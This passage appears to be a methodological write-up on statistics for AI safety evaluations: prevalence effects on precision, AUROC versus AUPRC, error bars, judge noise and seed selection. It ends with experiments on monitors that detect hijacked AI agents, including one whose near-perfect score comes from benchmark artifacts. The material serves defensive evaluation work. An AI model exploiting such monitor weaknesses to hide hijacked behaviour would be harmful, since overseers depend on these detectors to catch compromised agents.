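For this detector, the ratio of recall to false-positive rate is 4. At 2% prevalence there is one attack for every 49 harmless sessions, so there are 4 real alarms for every 49 false ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the ratio would have to be 49, which means cutting the false-positive rate from 20% to 1.6% without losing any recall. At 0.1% prevalence, the same target would require a false-positive rate of 0.08%.

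This assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay fixed when prevalence changes. They do if the benchmark's builders add or remove items of each class at random. If the builders instead add harmless prompts that look like attacks, the false-positive rate will rise, and the formula must use the new rate.

### What a useless detector scores

A detector that flags nothing is right about every harmless item, so its accuracy is 1 − π, where π is the share of harmful items. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) compares such a detector with a real screening model on 10,000 cases, of which 100 are positive. The model finds 80 of the 100 and raises 495 false alarms. Its accuracy is 94.9%, compared with 99.0% for the detector that flags nothing.

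F1 has the opposite weakness. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

A detector with no information gets its best expected F1 by flagging every item, because flagging a random share *q* of the items gives about 2π*q* / (π + *q*), which rises with *q*. This floor is 0.67 when half of the items are attacks, 0.93 when 86.3% are, and 0.04 when 2% are. An F1 of 0.90 would therefore be excellent on a test set with 2% attacks, but worse than flagging everything on the most attack-heavy set in Abbasi and colleagues' audit.

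A change in the ratio of attacks to harmless prompts can look like progress. Suppose a benchmark has 100 attacks and 900 harmless prompts, on which the detector from the table gets an F1 of 0.44. To save money, the next version keeps only 100 of the harmless prompts, chosen at random. The same detector gets 0.80 on the new version. A worse detector, with a recall of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.30, would get 0.70, and its developers could report a gain of 26 points over the first detector's original score.

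Making attacks rarer can also raise reported accuracy. Baygin and colleagues held recall at 0.80 and the false-positive rate at 0.10 while lowering the prevalence of attacks from 50% to 0.1%. F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.02, but accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.90.

F1 also depends on which class the evaluator calls positive. In another of their examples, a classifier finds 40 of 50 rare items and wrongly flags 20 of 950 common ones. Its F1 is 0.73 with the rare class as positive and 0.98 with the common class as positive. When attacks are rare, a paper can thus report a much higher F1 for the same detector decisions if it treats safe prompts, rather than attacks, as the positive class.

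### Why AUROC does not move

AUROC is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless session. Adding more harmless sessions of the same kind doesn't change that chance, so AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, consider AUROC's insensitivity to class balance an advantage. They simulated a weak, a middling and a strong classifier on 10,000 items, with one positive for every 1, 9 or 99 negatives. Over 1,000 repetitions, each classifier's typical AUROC was the same at all three ratios, so the classifiers' ranking was too. That makes AUROC useful for comparing results from test sets with different shares of attacks, if the items are otherwise similar.

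Pinker (2018), in *Reporting accuracy of rare event classifiers*, warns that a high AUROC can mislead readers when the event is rare. He gives the example of a system that used hospital records to predict which patients would die within 24 hours, with an AUROC of 0.95. A news story described this as 0.95 out of a perfect score of 1.0, which Pinker expects the public to read as a 95% chance of death for a patient the system flags. Only 2.3% of the patients died, so a flagged patient's actual chance of death could be far lower, and the researchers hadn't reported it. Abbasi and colleagues tested an agent monitor with a similar gap, an AUROC of 0.879 but a precision of 7.6% at 2% prevalence.

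Richardson and colleagues are right that rare positives do not inflate AUROC. Pinker's objection is really to readers using AUROC to judge how far to trust an alarm, which it does not measure at any prevalence.

Rare positives do make AUROC noisier. The earlier example of 1,000 sessions has 19,600 pairs but only 20 attacks, so each attack appears in 980 pairs. If one attack drops from scoring above every harmless session to scoring below all of them, AUROC falls by 0.05. In Pinker's simulation, with 1,000 cases per run, the mean AUROC stayed near 0.76 as prevalence fell from 50% to 2.5%, but the standard error of the mean over 100 runs rose from 0.001 to 0.005. AUROC therefore had a standard deviation of about 0.05 across runs at 2.5% prevalence.

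More positives reduce the noise in an AUROC estimate. For a medical risk model with a true AUROC of 0.72 and a prevalence of 10%, *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* gives standard errors of 0.036 with 50 positives, 0.026 with 100 and 0.018 with 200.

Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, scored random predictions 100 times at each of a range of class ratios, from 99 positives per negative to 99 negatives per positive. The average AUROC was about 0.5 throughout, while the average F1 rose to about 0.70 when nearly all the items were positive. But AUROC also varied the most from run to run. At the ratio where its spread was widest, the runs that scored above average did so by about 0.25, so a detector that guesses at random could easily score 0.75 in a lucky run.

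A deviation that large is expected when the test set has a single positive. AUROC is then the share of negatives that this one item outscores, and under random scoring it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With 20 attacks among 1,000 sessions, the standard deviation under random scoring is about 0.065, so a score of 0.75 would be nearly four standard deviations above chance. The reliability of the score therefore depends on the number of attacks (or of harmless items, if those are scarcer), and a test set with 1% attacks is fine if it is big enough.

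### The dispute over AUPRC

Many researchers prefer AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, when positives are rare. They usually compute it as average precision. Starting from the highest threshold and working down,

average precision = Σ (*R*<sub>k</sub> − *R*<sub>k−1</sub>) × *P*<sub>k</sub>

where *R*<sub>k</sub> and *P*<sub>k</sub> are recall and precision at the *k*th threshold. A random ranking scores about π, so the floor moves with the test set. In Hermary and colleagues' experiment it rose roughly in line with the share of positives, and on a common image benchmark where 90% of the test items are anomalies, an AUPRC of 0.90 could come from random predictions. Real classifiers' scores move as well. Baygin and colleagues took 100 positives and 100 negatives and then repeated each negative until there were 9,900. AUROC was 0.866 both times, but average precision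 fell from 0.884 to 0.354.

*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives the usual case for AUPRC. The paper compares two simulated classifiers that both had an AUROC of 0.8. The first put many positives at the very top of its ranking, while the second mixed negatives in with them. With 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives, the second classifier had produced 1,600 false positives by the time it found half of the positives, so only about a quarter of the items it had flagged were positives. The first classifier had a higher AUPRC, even though the AUROCs were equal.

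They also re-tested published tools for finding a type of gene, using 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, at 0.886 compared with 0.772 for MiRFinder, but MiRFinder had a higher AUPRC than RNAmicro, at 0.106 compared with 0.054.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, deny that rare positives are a reason to prefer AUPRC. Their argument starts from a theorem that writes the two areas in the same form. Let *t* be the score of a randomly chosen positive, and use it as the threshold. Then

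AUROC = 1 − average over *t* of FPR(*t*)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average over *t* of [FPR(*t*) / share of all items scoring above *t*]

Apart from the fixed factor 1 − π, the only difference is that AUPRC divides by the share of items above the threshold. That share is small at high thresholds, so false alarms there lower AUPRC more, while AUROC gives them the same weight at every threshold.

Their second theorem draws out what this means for improving a model. Call it a mistake when a negative sits directly above a positive in the ranking. Correcting any mistake raises AUROC by the same amount, but correcting one near the top raises AUPRC by more. For example, suppose that ten sessions include two attacks, ranked second and sixth:

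| | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks ranked 2nd and 6th | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| First attack moves up to 1st | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Second attack moves up to 5th | 0.75 | 0.45 |

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUPRC and AUROC should depend on which mistakes matter. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are a serious problem and only the top-ranked cases will be examined, as when chemists pick a few molecules for expensive trials. They recommend AUROC when missing a positive would be very harmful, or when nobody knows yet how people will use the model.

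They also argue that AUPRC can be unfair. If positives are much more common in one group than in another, the positives in that group tend to have higher scores, so correcting errors there raises AUPRC most. The theorem behind this makes the strong assumption that the model's scores are perfectly calibrated for the group with few positives. In a simulation where positives made up 5% of one group and 1% of the other, repeatedly choosing the best of 15 random adjustments by AUPRC improved the ranking in the 5% group and worsened it in the 1% group. Choosing by AUROC improved both. On four real datasets, the effect was mild, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. A safety team that selects a detector by AUPRC could still neglect a language in which attacks are rare.

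The claim that AUPRC is better when positives are rare is more popular than its support warrants. McDermott and colleagues found it in 424 papers. Of these, 167 gave no citation and another 135 cited only works that do not make the claim.

Saito and Rehmsmeier's example still exposes a weakness of AUROC, since much of the area comes from false-positive rates no operator would accept. AUPRC is one remedy, and partial AUROC is another. Richardson and colleagues calculate the area only up to a false-positive rate of 10% and rescale it so that random scoring gives 0.5. This measure distinguishes between classifiers like Saito and Rehmsmeier's pair and doesn't change with prevalence.

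### Precision at a chosen prevalence

To make AUPRC scores from different test sets comparable, precision has to be corrected at each threshold, before averaging. Subtracting the floor from AUPRC or dividing by it is not enough. Richardson and colleagues tried both and found that the result still changed with prevalence, by an amount that depended on the classifier.

Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, do this by choosing a reference prevalence π₀ and reweighting the false positives:

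calibrated precision = TP / (TP + *c* × FP), where *c* = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

This is the Bayes formula with π₀ in place of π. If the detector from the first table catches 80 of 100 attacks and flags 20 of 100 harmless sessions, then *c* is 49 for a reference prevalence of 2%, and calibrated precision is 80 / (80 + 980), or 7.5%. Replacing precision with calibrated precision in the formulas for average precision and F1 gives calibrated versions of both. Siblini and colleagues tested the method on credit-card data with 0.17% fraud. The formula closely matched the average from 1,000 random subsamples with the chosen prevalence, without requiring the subsamples to be drawn.

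Researchers have begun to use these corrections on AI systems. Abbasi and colleagues report calibrated average precision for agent monitors at prevalences from 1% to 10%, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses a calibrated F1 in work on sparse autoencoders.

The choice of reference prevalence, π₀, can change which model ranks first. On four datasets with under 1% positives, Siblini and colleagues found that calibrating to 50% ranked models more like AUROC than like ordinary AUPRC. They advise setting π₀ near the prevalence expected in use, or at the lowest plausible value to prepare for the worst case. In AI safety the real attack rate is normally unknown, so it makes sense to report results at several values of π₀.

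### Choosing a metric by its question

Suppose an operator has to choose between two detectors. Detector A has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.10, and detector B has a recall of 0.50 and a false-positive rate of 0.01.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, any prevalence | 0.90 | 0.745 |
| Matthews correlation, 50% attacks | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Matthews correlation, 2% attacks | 0.35 | 0.49 |
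| Precision, 2% attacks | 16% | 51% |

Balanced accuracy is macro recall for two classes, the mean of recall and the true-negative rate (1 − false-positive rate). It equals the accuracy a detector would have if half of all sessions were attacks. It does not change with prevalence, and every uninformed detector scores 0.5. But it gives equal weight to a percentage point of recall and a percentage point of false-positive rate, even though at 2% prevalence a point of false-positive rate covers 49 times as many sessions. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on a challenge in early cancer detection, warns that a model can do well on balanced accuracy and still raise a prohibitive number of false alarms.

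The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how strongly a detector's flags correlate with the true labels on a particular test set:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts and stays the same if the evaluator swaps the positive and negative classes. A detector that flags at random scores 0 on average. These properties make MCC a better summary than F1 for a single test set, but its scores still aren't comparable across test sets. In Baygin and colleagues' example, MCC fell from 0.70 to 0.07 as prevalence fell from 50% to 0.1%, with recall and false-positive rate fixed. In the example here, MCC ranks detector A first on a balanced test set and detector B first when attacks are rare. Opitz shows that an extra error can sometimes raise MCC.

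The operator can't tell from either metric whether A is the better detector or merely has a lower threshold. To find out, they could raise A's threshold until its false-positive rate is also 1% and compare the two recalls. For a service with 100,000 harmless sessions a day, that rate means 1,000 false alarms a day. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate measures the share of attacks a detector catches while keeping false alarms to a set level. It doesn't depend on prevalence, and the operator can use the Bayes formula to convert it into precision for whatever attack rate they expect.

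Measuring recall at a fixed false-positive rate requires many harmless items. In a test set with 100 of them, a false-positive rate of 1% is one item, so a single odd prompt can determine the threshold and therefore the reported recall.

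## The statistics of error bars and repeated runs

Small test sets make every rate noisy, including a detector's false-positive rate. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judging sometimes make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. Error bars show how much of a reported gain could be due to chance, if they cover the sources of chance that matter for the claim.

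### A fall from 12% to 8%

Suppose a developer tests an old and a new system on 100 prompts each, and harmful responses fall from 12% to 8%. For *n* independent prompts with a harmful share of *p*,

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

This gives standard errors of 3.2 percentage points for the old system and 2.7 for the new one. If the two sets of prompts are unrelated, the squares of the standard errors add, so the standard error of the difference is 4.2 points. The fall of 4 points is about 0.9 standard errors. A 95% confidence interval, which should contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Here it runs from a rise of 4.3 points to a fall of 12.3, so the new system could be much safer, no safer, or somewhat worse.

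The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each system needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

prompts, which comes to about 880 for a fall from 12% to 8%. With 100 prompts the power is only about 16%. Low power also inflates the gains that people publish. With 100 prompts, a difference must exceed about 8 points to be significant, so if the true fall is 4 points, any significant fall is roughly double the truth or more.

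The standard error formula fails when a system gives no harmful responses, because it then returns zero. A better approach is to find the failure rates that would make zero failures unlikely. A system with failure rate *p* passes 100 independent prompts with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3%. So 0 failures in 100 prompts rules out only rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. For *n* prompts without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

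### Items, responses, judges and training runs

A score could have come out differently if the evaluator had picked other prompts, if the model had sampled other responses, if another judge had marked them, or if the developer had trained the model with another seed. With *n* items, *K* responses to each item from each of *R* trained models, and *J* judges, a simple version of the variance is

variance of the mean = σ²<sub>item</sub>/*n* + σ²<sub>response</sub>/(*nKR*) + σ²<sub>training</sub>/*R* + σ²<sub>judge</sub>/*J*

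The standard error is the square root of this. The formula leaves out interactions, such as a judge who is harsh only on certain topics.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the first two terms for language models. In his example, the items' true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the item variance is 1/12 and the response variance is 1/6. The table uses these values, a single judge whose marks are taken as given, and an invented standard deviation of 2 points between training runs.

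| Design | Standard error for one fixed model | Standard error for the training method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 1 response each | 5.0 points | 5.4 points |
| 100 items, 4 responses each | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 100 items, unlimited responses | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 400 items, 1 response each | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Unlimited items | 0 | 2.0 |

Four hundred responses give a more precise estimate when they come from 400 different prompts than from 100 prompts sampled four times each. Even unlimited sampling of the 100 prompts gives a less precise estimate than one response to each of 400, because resampling doesn't reduce the variance due to the choice of prompts.

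Adding more items or responses doesn't reduce the variance between training runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that response seeds affect each item independently, so their effects partly cancel across items, while a training seed can shift many items together. Measuring that shift requires retraining the model. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, also separate variation between training runs from noise in evaluating a fixed model, and attribute most of the differences in stability between their methods to variation between runs. This variation matters for claims that a training method improves safety, but not for claims about one released model.

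The item term also depends on the claim. Keller and colleagues show that the usual standard error is valid for generalised accuracy but too wide for accuracy on the benchmark's exact questions. Some benchmarks report intervals based only on reruns of fixed items, which do not measure the uncertainty in generalised accuracy. In Wang's counterexample, two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions deterministically, and one gets 50 right while the other gets 52. Their scores would not vary across reruns, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse their order.

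*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) re-analysed the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computer tasks for agents. The leaderboard's published intervals include only the variation between reruns, and they separated four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. Once the analysis also included variation from the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent, the intervals overlapped in all 16 pairs.

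*The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single response per prompt misclassified 7.6% of prompts, and that behaviour was most stable at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next token. This setting removes the response term, but Miller advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise. In his example, the items' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Temperature zero rounds each rate to 0 or 1, which removes the response variance of 1/6 but triples the item variance from 1/12 to 1/4. With one response per item, the total variance is 1/4 either way, but at temperature zero the evaluator can no longer reduce it by resampling. Rounding can also change the score itself. If a model's first token decides whether it refuses, and it complies 10% of the time on every prompt, its failure rate will drop from 10% to zero at temperature zero.

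### How much the judge adds

Messing estimated how much the judge contributes to uncertainty in scores on AILuminate, the safety benchmark from MLCommons. Three language-model judges marked 141 responses from four systems. Differences in the judges' overall severity accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the mean score, and disagreement about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Variation between repeated calls with the same settings contributed less than 0.5%. Messing projected that using three judges and three prompt wordings would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one of each, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

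These shares apply to a system's absolute score. If the same judge scores both systems, the judge's general severity mostly cancels in the difference between their scores, as *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) notes in its breakdown of safety scores. The remaining bias is the one Chouldechova and colleagues described, which comes from a judge treating the two systems differently.

Repeated judging helps when single scores are erratic. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that 44.7% of the variance in its judge scores came from noise within the same question. But averaging can't fix errors that all the judges share. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels on adversarial tests and found that the judges did no better than chance on average.

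The remedy is to have people label a random sample and use it to estimate the judge's error. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, builds on a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form,

corrected rate = judge's rate on all items + (human rate − judge's rate) on the labelled items

Suppose a judge labels 12% of 1,000 responses harmful. If it labels 14% harmful on a sample of 100 where people label 10% harmful, subtracting the 4-point difference gives a corrected rate of 8%. The confidence interval must include the uncertainty from the human-labelled sample. Fuller versions of this correction give the judge's labels less weight when they predict the human labels poorly.

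Judge scores need the correction even when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, uncorrected judge scores produced false positives most often when standard agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because a slight bias produces a statistically significant difference when the judge has little random error. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced false positives but didn't eliminate them.

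### Comparing systems on the same prompts

Most evaluators give both systems the same prompts. Hard prompts then tend to be hard for both, and this shared difficulty drops out if the evaluator takes the difference on each prompt before averaging:

variance of the difference = [Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)] / *n*

The company with the safety filter sent 100 prompts four times each to both versions of its chatbot, and the mean rate of harmful responses fell from 20% to 12.5%. Treating system A's 400 responses as independent would give a standard error of 2.0 points, but the correct calculation uses the 100 prompt averages and gives 2.9. If the company treats the two systems as unrelated samples, the fall of 7.5 points has a standard error of 4.2 and an interval from −0.8 to 15.8.

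Suppose the filter never causes a failure, and system A also always failed on the ten prompts where system B always fails. The difference is then 25 points on 30 prompts and zero on the other 70. The mean difference has a standard error of 1.2 points, and the interval runs from 5.2 to 9.8. The company would have dismissed a real gain by ignoring the pairing.

Wang measured the benefit on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. To be distinguishable, two typical models had to differ by 11 points in an unpaired comparison, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and many responses per problem. Averaging over responses helped so much because response noise usually exceeded item noise once the models were paired. This is consistent with the earlier table because pairing removes much of the item term but leaves the response term.

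Wang found that when each system gives one response per item, the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score. By this rule, detecting the fall from 12% to 8% would require about 440 prompts, half the earlier figure. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, so a safety team should check whether the rule holds for its own results.

Miller's advice that new evaluations have at least 1,000 questions rests partly on an arithmetic error. For two models with evenly spread scores, no response noise and a correlation of 0.5, he calculates that pairing reduces the variance by a third, but his formula gives a reduction of half. Detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power therefore takes about 730 questions, not 969. Large evaluations are still a good idea, but the number of questions needed depends on the correlation and the size of the gain.

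### Many variants of one prompt

Benchmark builders often expand a small set of prompts by rewording them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), for example, started with 50 queries and used a language model to write five variants of each with different names, places and currencies, for a total of 300. The variants suited its purpose, which was to test whether judges are consistent. But anyone who used such a set to measure a failure rate would have fewer than 300 independent items.

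For clusters of *m* items whose results have a correlation of ρ within each cluster,

effective number of items = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

300 items in clusters of six are equivalent to 86 independent items if the correlation within clusters is 0.5, and to 50 if it is 1. At a failure rate of 10%, the standard error is 1.7 points if the evaluator ignores the clusters, 3.2 points at a correlation of 0.5, and 4.2 points at a correlation of 1.

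Miller's clustered standard error avoids having to know ρ. It adds the products of deviations for every pair of items in the same cluster:

SE²<sub>clustered</sub> = SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ<sub>c</sub> Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> (*s*<sub>ic</sub> − *s̄*)(*s*<sub>jc</sub> − *s̄*)

where *s*<sub>ic</sub> is the score on item *i* in cluster *c* and *s̄* is the overall mean. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%. To compare two systems on clustered prompts, the evaluator applies the same formula to the differences.

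This correction needs a reasonable number of clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which clustered intervals were still too narrow on small datasets and a hierarchical Bayesian model did better. Such a model gives each cluster its own success rate, assumes that these rates come from a common distribution, and estimates the rates and the distribution together, so the estimates for clusters with little data also draw on data from the other clusters. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, provides software for fitting these models.

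Evaluators don't always know which prompts belong together. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray group prompts by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of their meaning) and then fit a hierarchical model. On benchmarks that test robustness to attack, their method reduced the mean absolute error of the estimates by 4% to 73%.

### When the normal approximation fails

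The intervals described so far assume that an average over items follows a normal distribution, which the central limit theorem guarantees only for large samples. Miller relied on this theorem, but Bowyer and colleagues object that many specialised benchmarks are too small for it to apply. They simulated tests with 3 to 100 items and true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. At 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true success rate 92.5% of the time.

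That average is mild compared with what happens at the low failure rates common in safety work. If the true rate is 2%, 13% of tests with 100 prompts will show no failures and produce an interval of zero width. The normal interval then contains the truth only about 87% of the time. Several alternatives handle small counts better:

| 95% interval | 0 failures in 100 | 8 failures in 100 |
|---|---|---|
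| Normal | 0% to 0% | 2.7% to 13.3% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 4.1% to 15.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson (exact) | 0% to 3.6% | 3.5% to 15.2% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0% to 3.6% | 4.2% to 15.0% |

The upper limits for zero failures are a little above the earlier 3% because these intervals are two-sided. Wilson's interval contains every rate *p* for which the observed rate *p̂* lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated at *p* itself:

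(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage and is usually wider than necessary. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. After *k* failures in *n* trials, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*), and the interval is its middle 95%. Bayesian methods can also give the probability that one system is safer than another. If the old system fails 12 times and the new one fails 8 times in unrelated samples of 100, the probability that the new system is safer is about 82%.

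Bayesian intervals also work for F1, which isn't an average over items. Bowyer and colleagues put a uniform prior on the proportions in the four cells of the confusion matrix, draw many plausible matrices and compute F1 for each. The earlier detector, with 16 true positives, 8 false positives and 4 false negatives, had an F1 of 0.73, and this method gives an interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.84. A rival detector would need a very large lead to be clearly better on 100 sessions.

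Small counts also cause problems in paired comparisons. Suppose that in the fall from 12 failures to 8, both systems faced the same prompts and the second failed only on prompts that the first had also failed. The paired normal test gives a *p*-value of 0.04, which looks significant. But the results differed on only four prompts, and if each difference were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight. The exact version of McNemar's test, which uses only those four prompts, therefore gives 0.125. Its less conservative mid-*p* version gives 0.06.

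Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for paired results. Arawjo disagrees, having found that a simple adjusted interval by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage and controlled false positives better on tests with 15 to 100 items. They disagree partly because they judge intervals by different standards. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true success rates in their main simulations from the same prior that their Bayesian intervals assume, which guarantees correct coverage on average. They also tried mismatched priors, and the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than normal-approximation intervals. Arawjo looked for the worst cases, which is a stricter test and probably a better one for safety benchmarks because their failure rates cluster near zero.

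Both papers advise against using the bootstrap on small test sets. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed items, so if no observed item is a failure, no resample will contain one. For single rates, both papers accept Wilson's interval, which can be computed in one line of code.

### Error bars over seeds

Suppose a researcher trains a defended model with five seeds and measures attack success rates of 16%, 18%, 20%, 22% and 24%. The mean is 20% and the standard deviation is 3.2 points. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by √5, which is 1.4 points. A paper could print either "20 ± 3.2" or "20 ± 1.4".

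The standard error is the right figure for judging a training method's average result, and the standard deviation is right for someone who will train the model once. If a paper reports the standard error and readers mistake it for the standard deviation, they would expect about two-thirds of runs to fall between 18.6% and 21.4%, but only one of the five does. The author checklist appended to *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes a request that authors state which of the two they show.

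Even if the standard error is correctly labelled, multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% interval that is too narrow when there are few seeds, because the standard deviation is itself a rough estimate. Student's *t* distribution allows for this with a larger multiplier, which is 2.78 for five seeds and 4.30 for three. With three seeds, an interval that uses 1.96 contains the true mean only 81% of the time, even if the results are normally distributed. The company's three runs of system A gave 18%, 20% and 22%, so the standard error is 1.15 points. The normal interval is 17.7% to 22.3%, and the *t* interval is 15.0% to 25.0%.

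After this correction, the interval for the filter's gain still excludes zero. System B's three runs averaged 12.5% with the same spread, and the *t* interval for the 7.5-point difference runs from 3.0 to 12.0 points. This interval still accounts only for variation between runs on the same 100 prompts.

Choosing the best seed distorts results more, because it shifts the score itself. The best of five independent results from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If a training method's attack success rate has a standard deviation of 3.2 points across seeds, reporting the lowest of five rates creates an expected gain of 3.7 points over an identical method reported by its mean. The expected bias is the same if the baseline is a single run. If both methods report their best of five, the bias cancels only when their results are equally variable, and otherwise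 it favours the more variable method.

The advantage of picking the best score grows with the number of tries, to 1.54 standard deviations for ten and about 2 for 27. Messing chose 27 because Meta tested that many private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on head-to-head votes, and published only the top score. Using a sample of Arena matches, Messing estimated that if a single language-model judge with one prompt replaced the voters, picking the best of 27 would add 56 rating points by chance. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduced the estimate to 32 points.

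A developer may still have good reason to release the best of five models, since some training runs do produce safer ones. To get an unbiased score for that model, the developer needs to test it again on prompts that weren't used to select it. A claim about the training method should be based on the mean over all five seeds.

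## Experiments on detectors when attacks are rare

By Bayes' rule, most of a detector's alarms will be false if attacks are rare enough. How rare they must be depends on the detector's recall and false-positive rate. Abbasi and colleagues measured both for detectors that look for signs of hijacking in an AI agent's tool calls.

### Detectors of hijacked agents

Their audit of eleven earlier evaluations shows why the question was open. None of the eleven varied the share of attacks in its test set, and only four reported a measure that covers all thresholds, such as AUROC. Most of the others reported precision, F1 or similar metrics at a single threshold, even though the share of attacks differed widely between their test sets. Six of the eleven did not test on data from a second source. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed some evaluations.

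For their own experiments, Abbasi and colleagues used two benchmarks. AgentDrift has 12,536 sessions, written by a language model, in which an agent handles email, banking, web, coding or medical tasks. Its harmless sessions include 1,500 "hard negatives", which are harder for detectors to distinguish from attacks. AgentDojo provides recorded runs of five commercial models under staged attacks, and a run counts as compromised if the attacker achieved their goal. After filtering, 2,294 compromised runs and only 392 benign ones remained.

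The researchers set each detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, because choosing it on the test data would overstate the detector's performance. They then measured recall and the false-positive rate on 831 attacked and 825 harmless AgentDrift sessions, and used Bayes' rule to calculate precision at attack rates from 1% to 10%.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% attacks |
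|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on behaviour (session length, number of tools and so on) | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Regression on behaviour and tool names | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Neural network on the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Classifier on the full text | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% |

The main result comes from the second detector, which would catch about 15 of the 20 attacks in 1,000 sessions and raise about 188 false alarms, or 12.2 for every attack caught. On the test set, where half the sessions are attacks, its precision is about 80%. Its calibrated average precision at a 2% attack rate is 0.232, well above the 0.022 of random scores, so its ranking of sessions is informative even though most of its alarms are false.

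The sequence network's AUROC is only 0.057 higher, but its precision is three times as high. Some of the difference in precision comes from the network's threshold, at which it caught 68% of the test attacks instead of the intended 80%. A stricter threshold usually means fewer false alarms, so a gain in precision is hard to interpret without the recall.

The text classifier looks nearly perfect because of how the benchmark was made. Each type of session had its own template, and the string "2026" appears in 74% of the benign training sessions but under 5% of the attacked ones. Removing digits barely changed the AUROC, so the differences between session types are spread over many words. The same classifier had an AUROC of 0.520 on AgentDojo, where none of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance.

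Precision also depends on which harmless sessions the test includes. The regression with tool names flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. At 2% attacks, its precision is 11.7% if all the harmless sessions are ordinary, 7.6% with the benchmark's mix (27% hard negatives), and 3.9% if all are hard negatives. A developer could therefore triple the reported precision of the same detector, at the same attack rate, by testing it on only ordinary sessions instead of only hard negatives.

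Abbasi and colleagues conclude that precision depends as much on the mix of negatives as on prevalence. That claim is a little strong, because by their formula, raising the share of attacks from 1% to 10% increases this detector's precision eightfold, from 3.9% to 31%. But readers need to know both the mix and the prevalence to interpret a precision figure properly.

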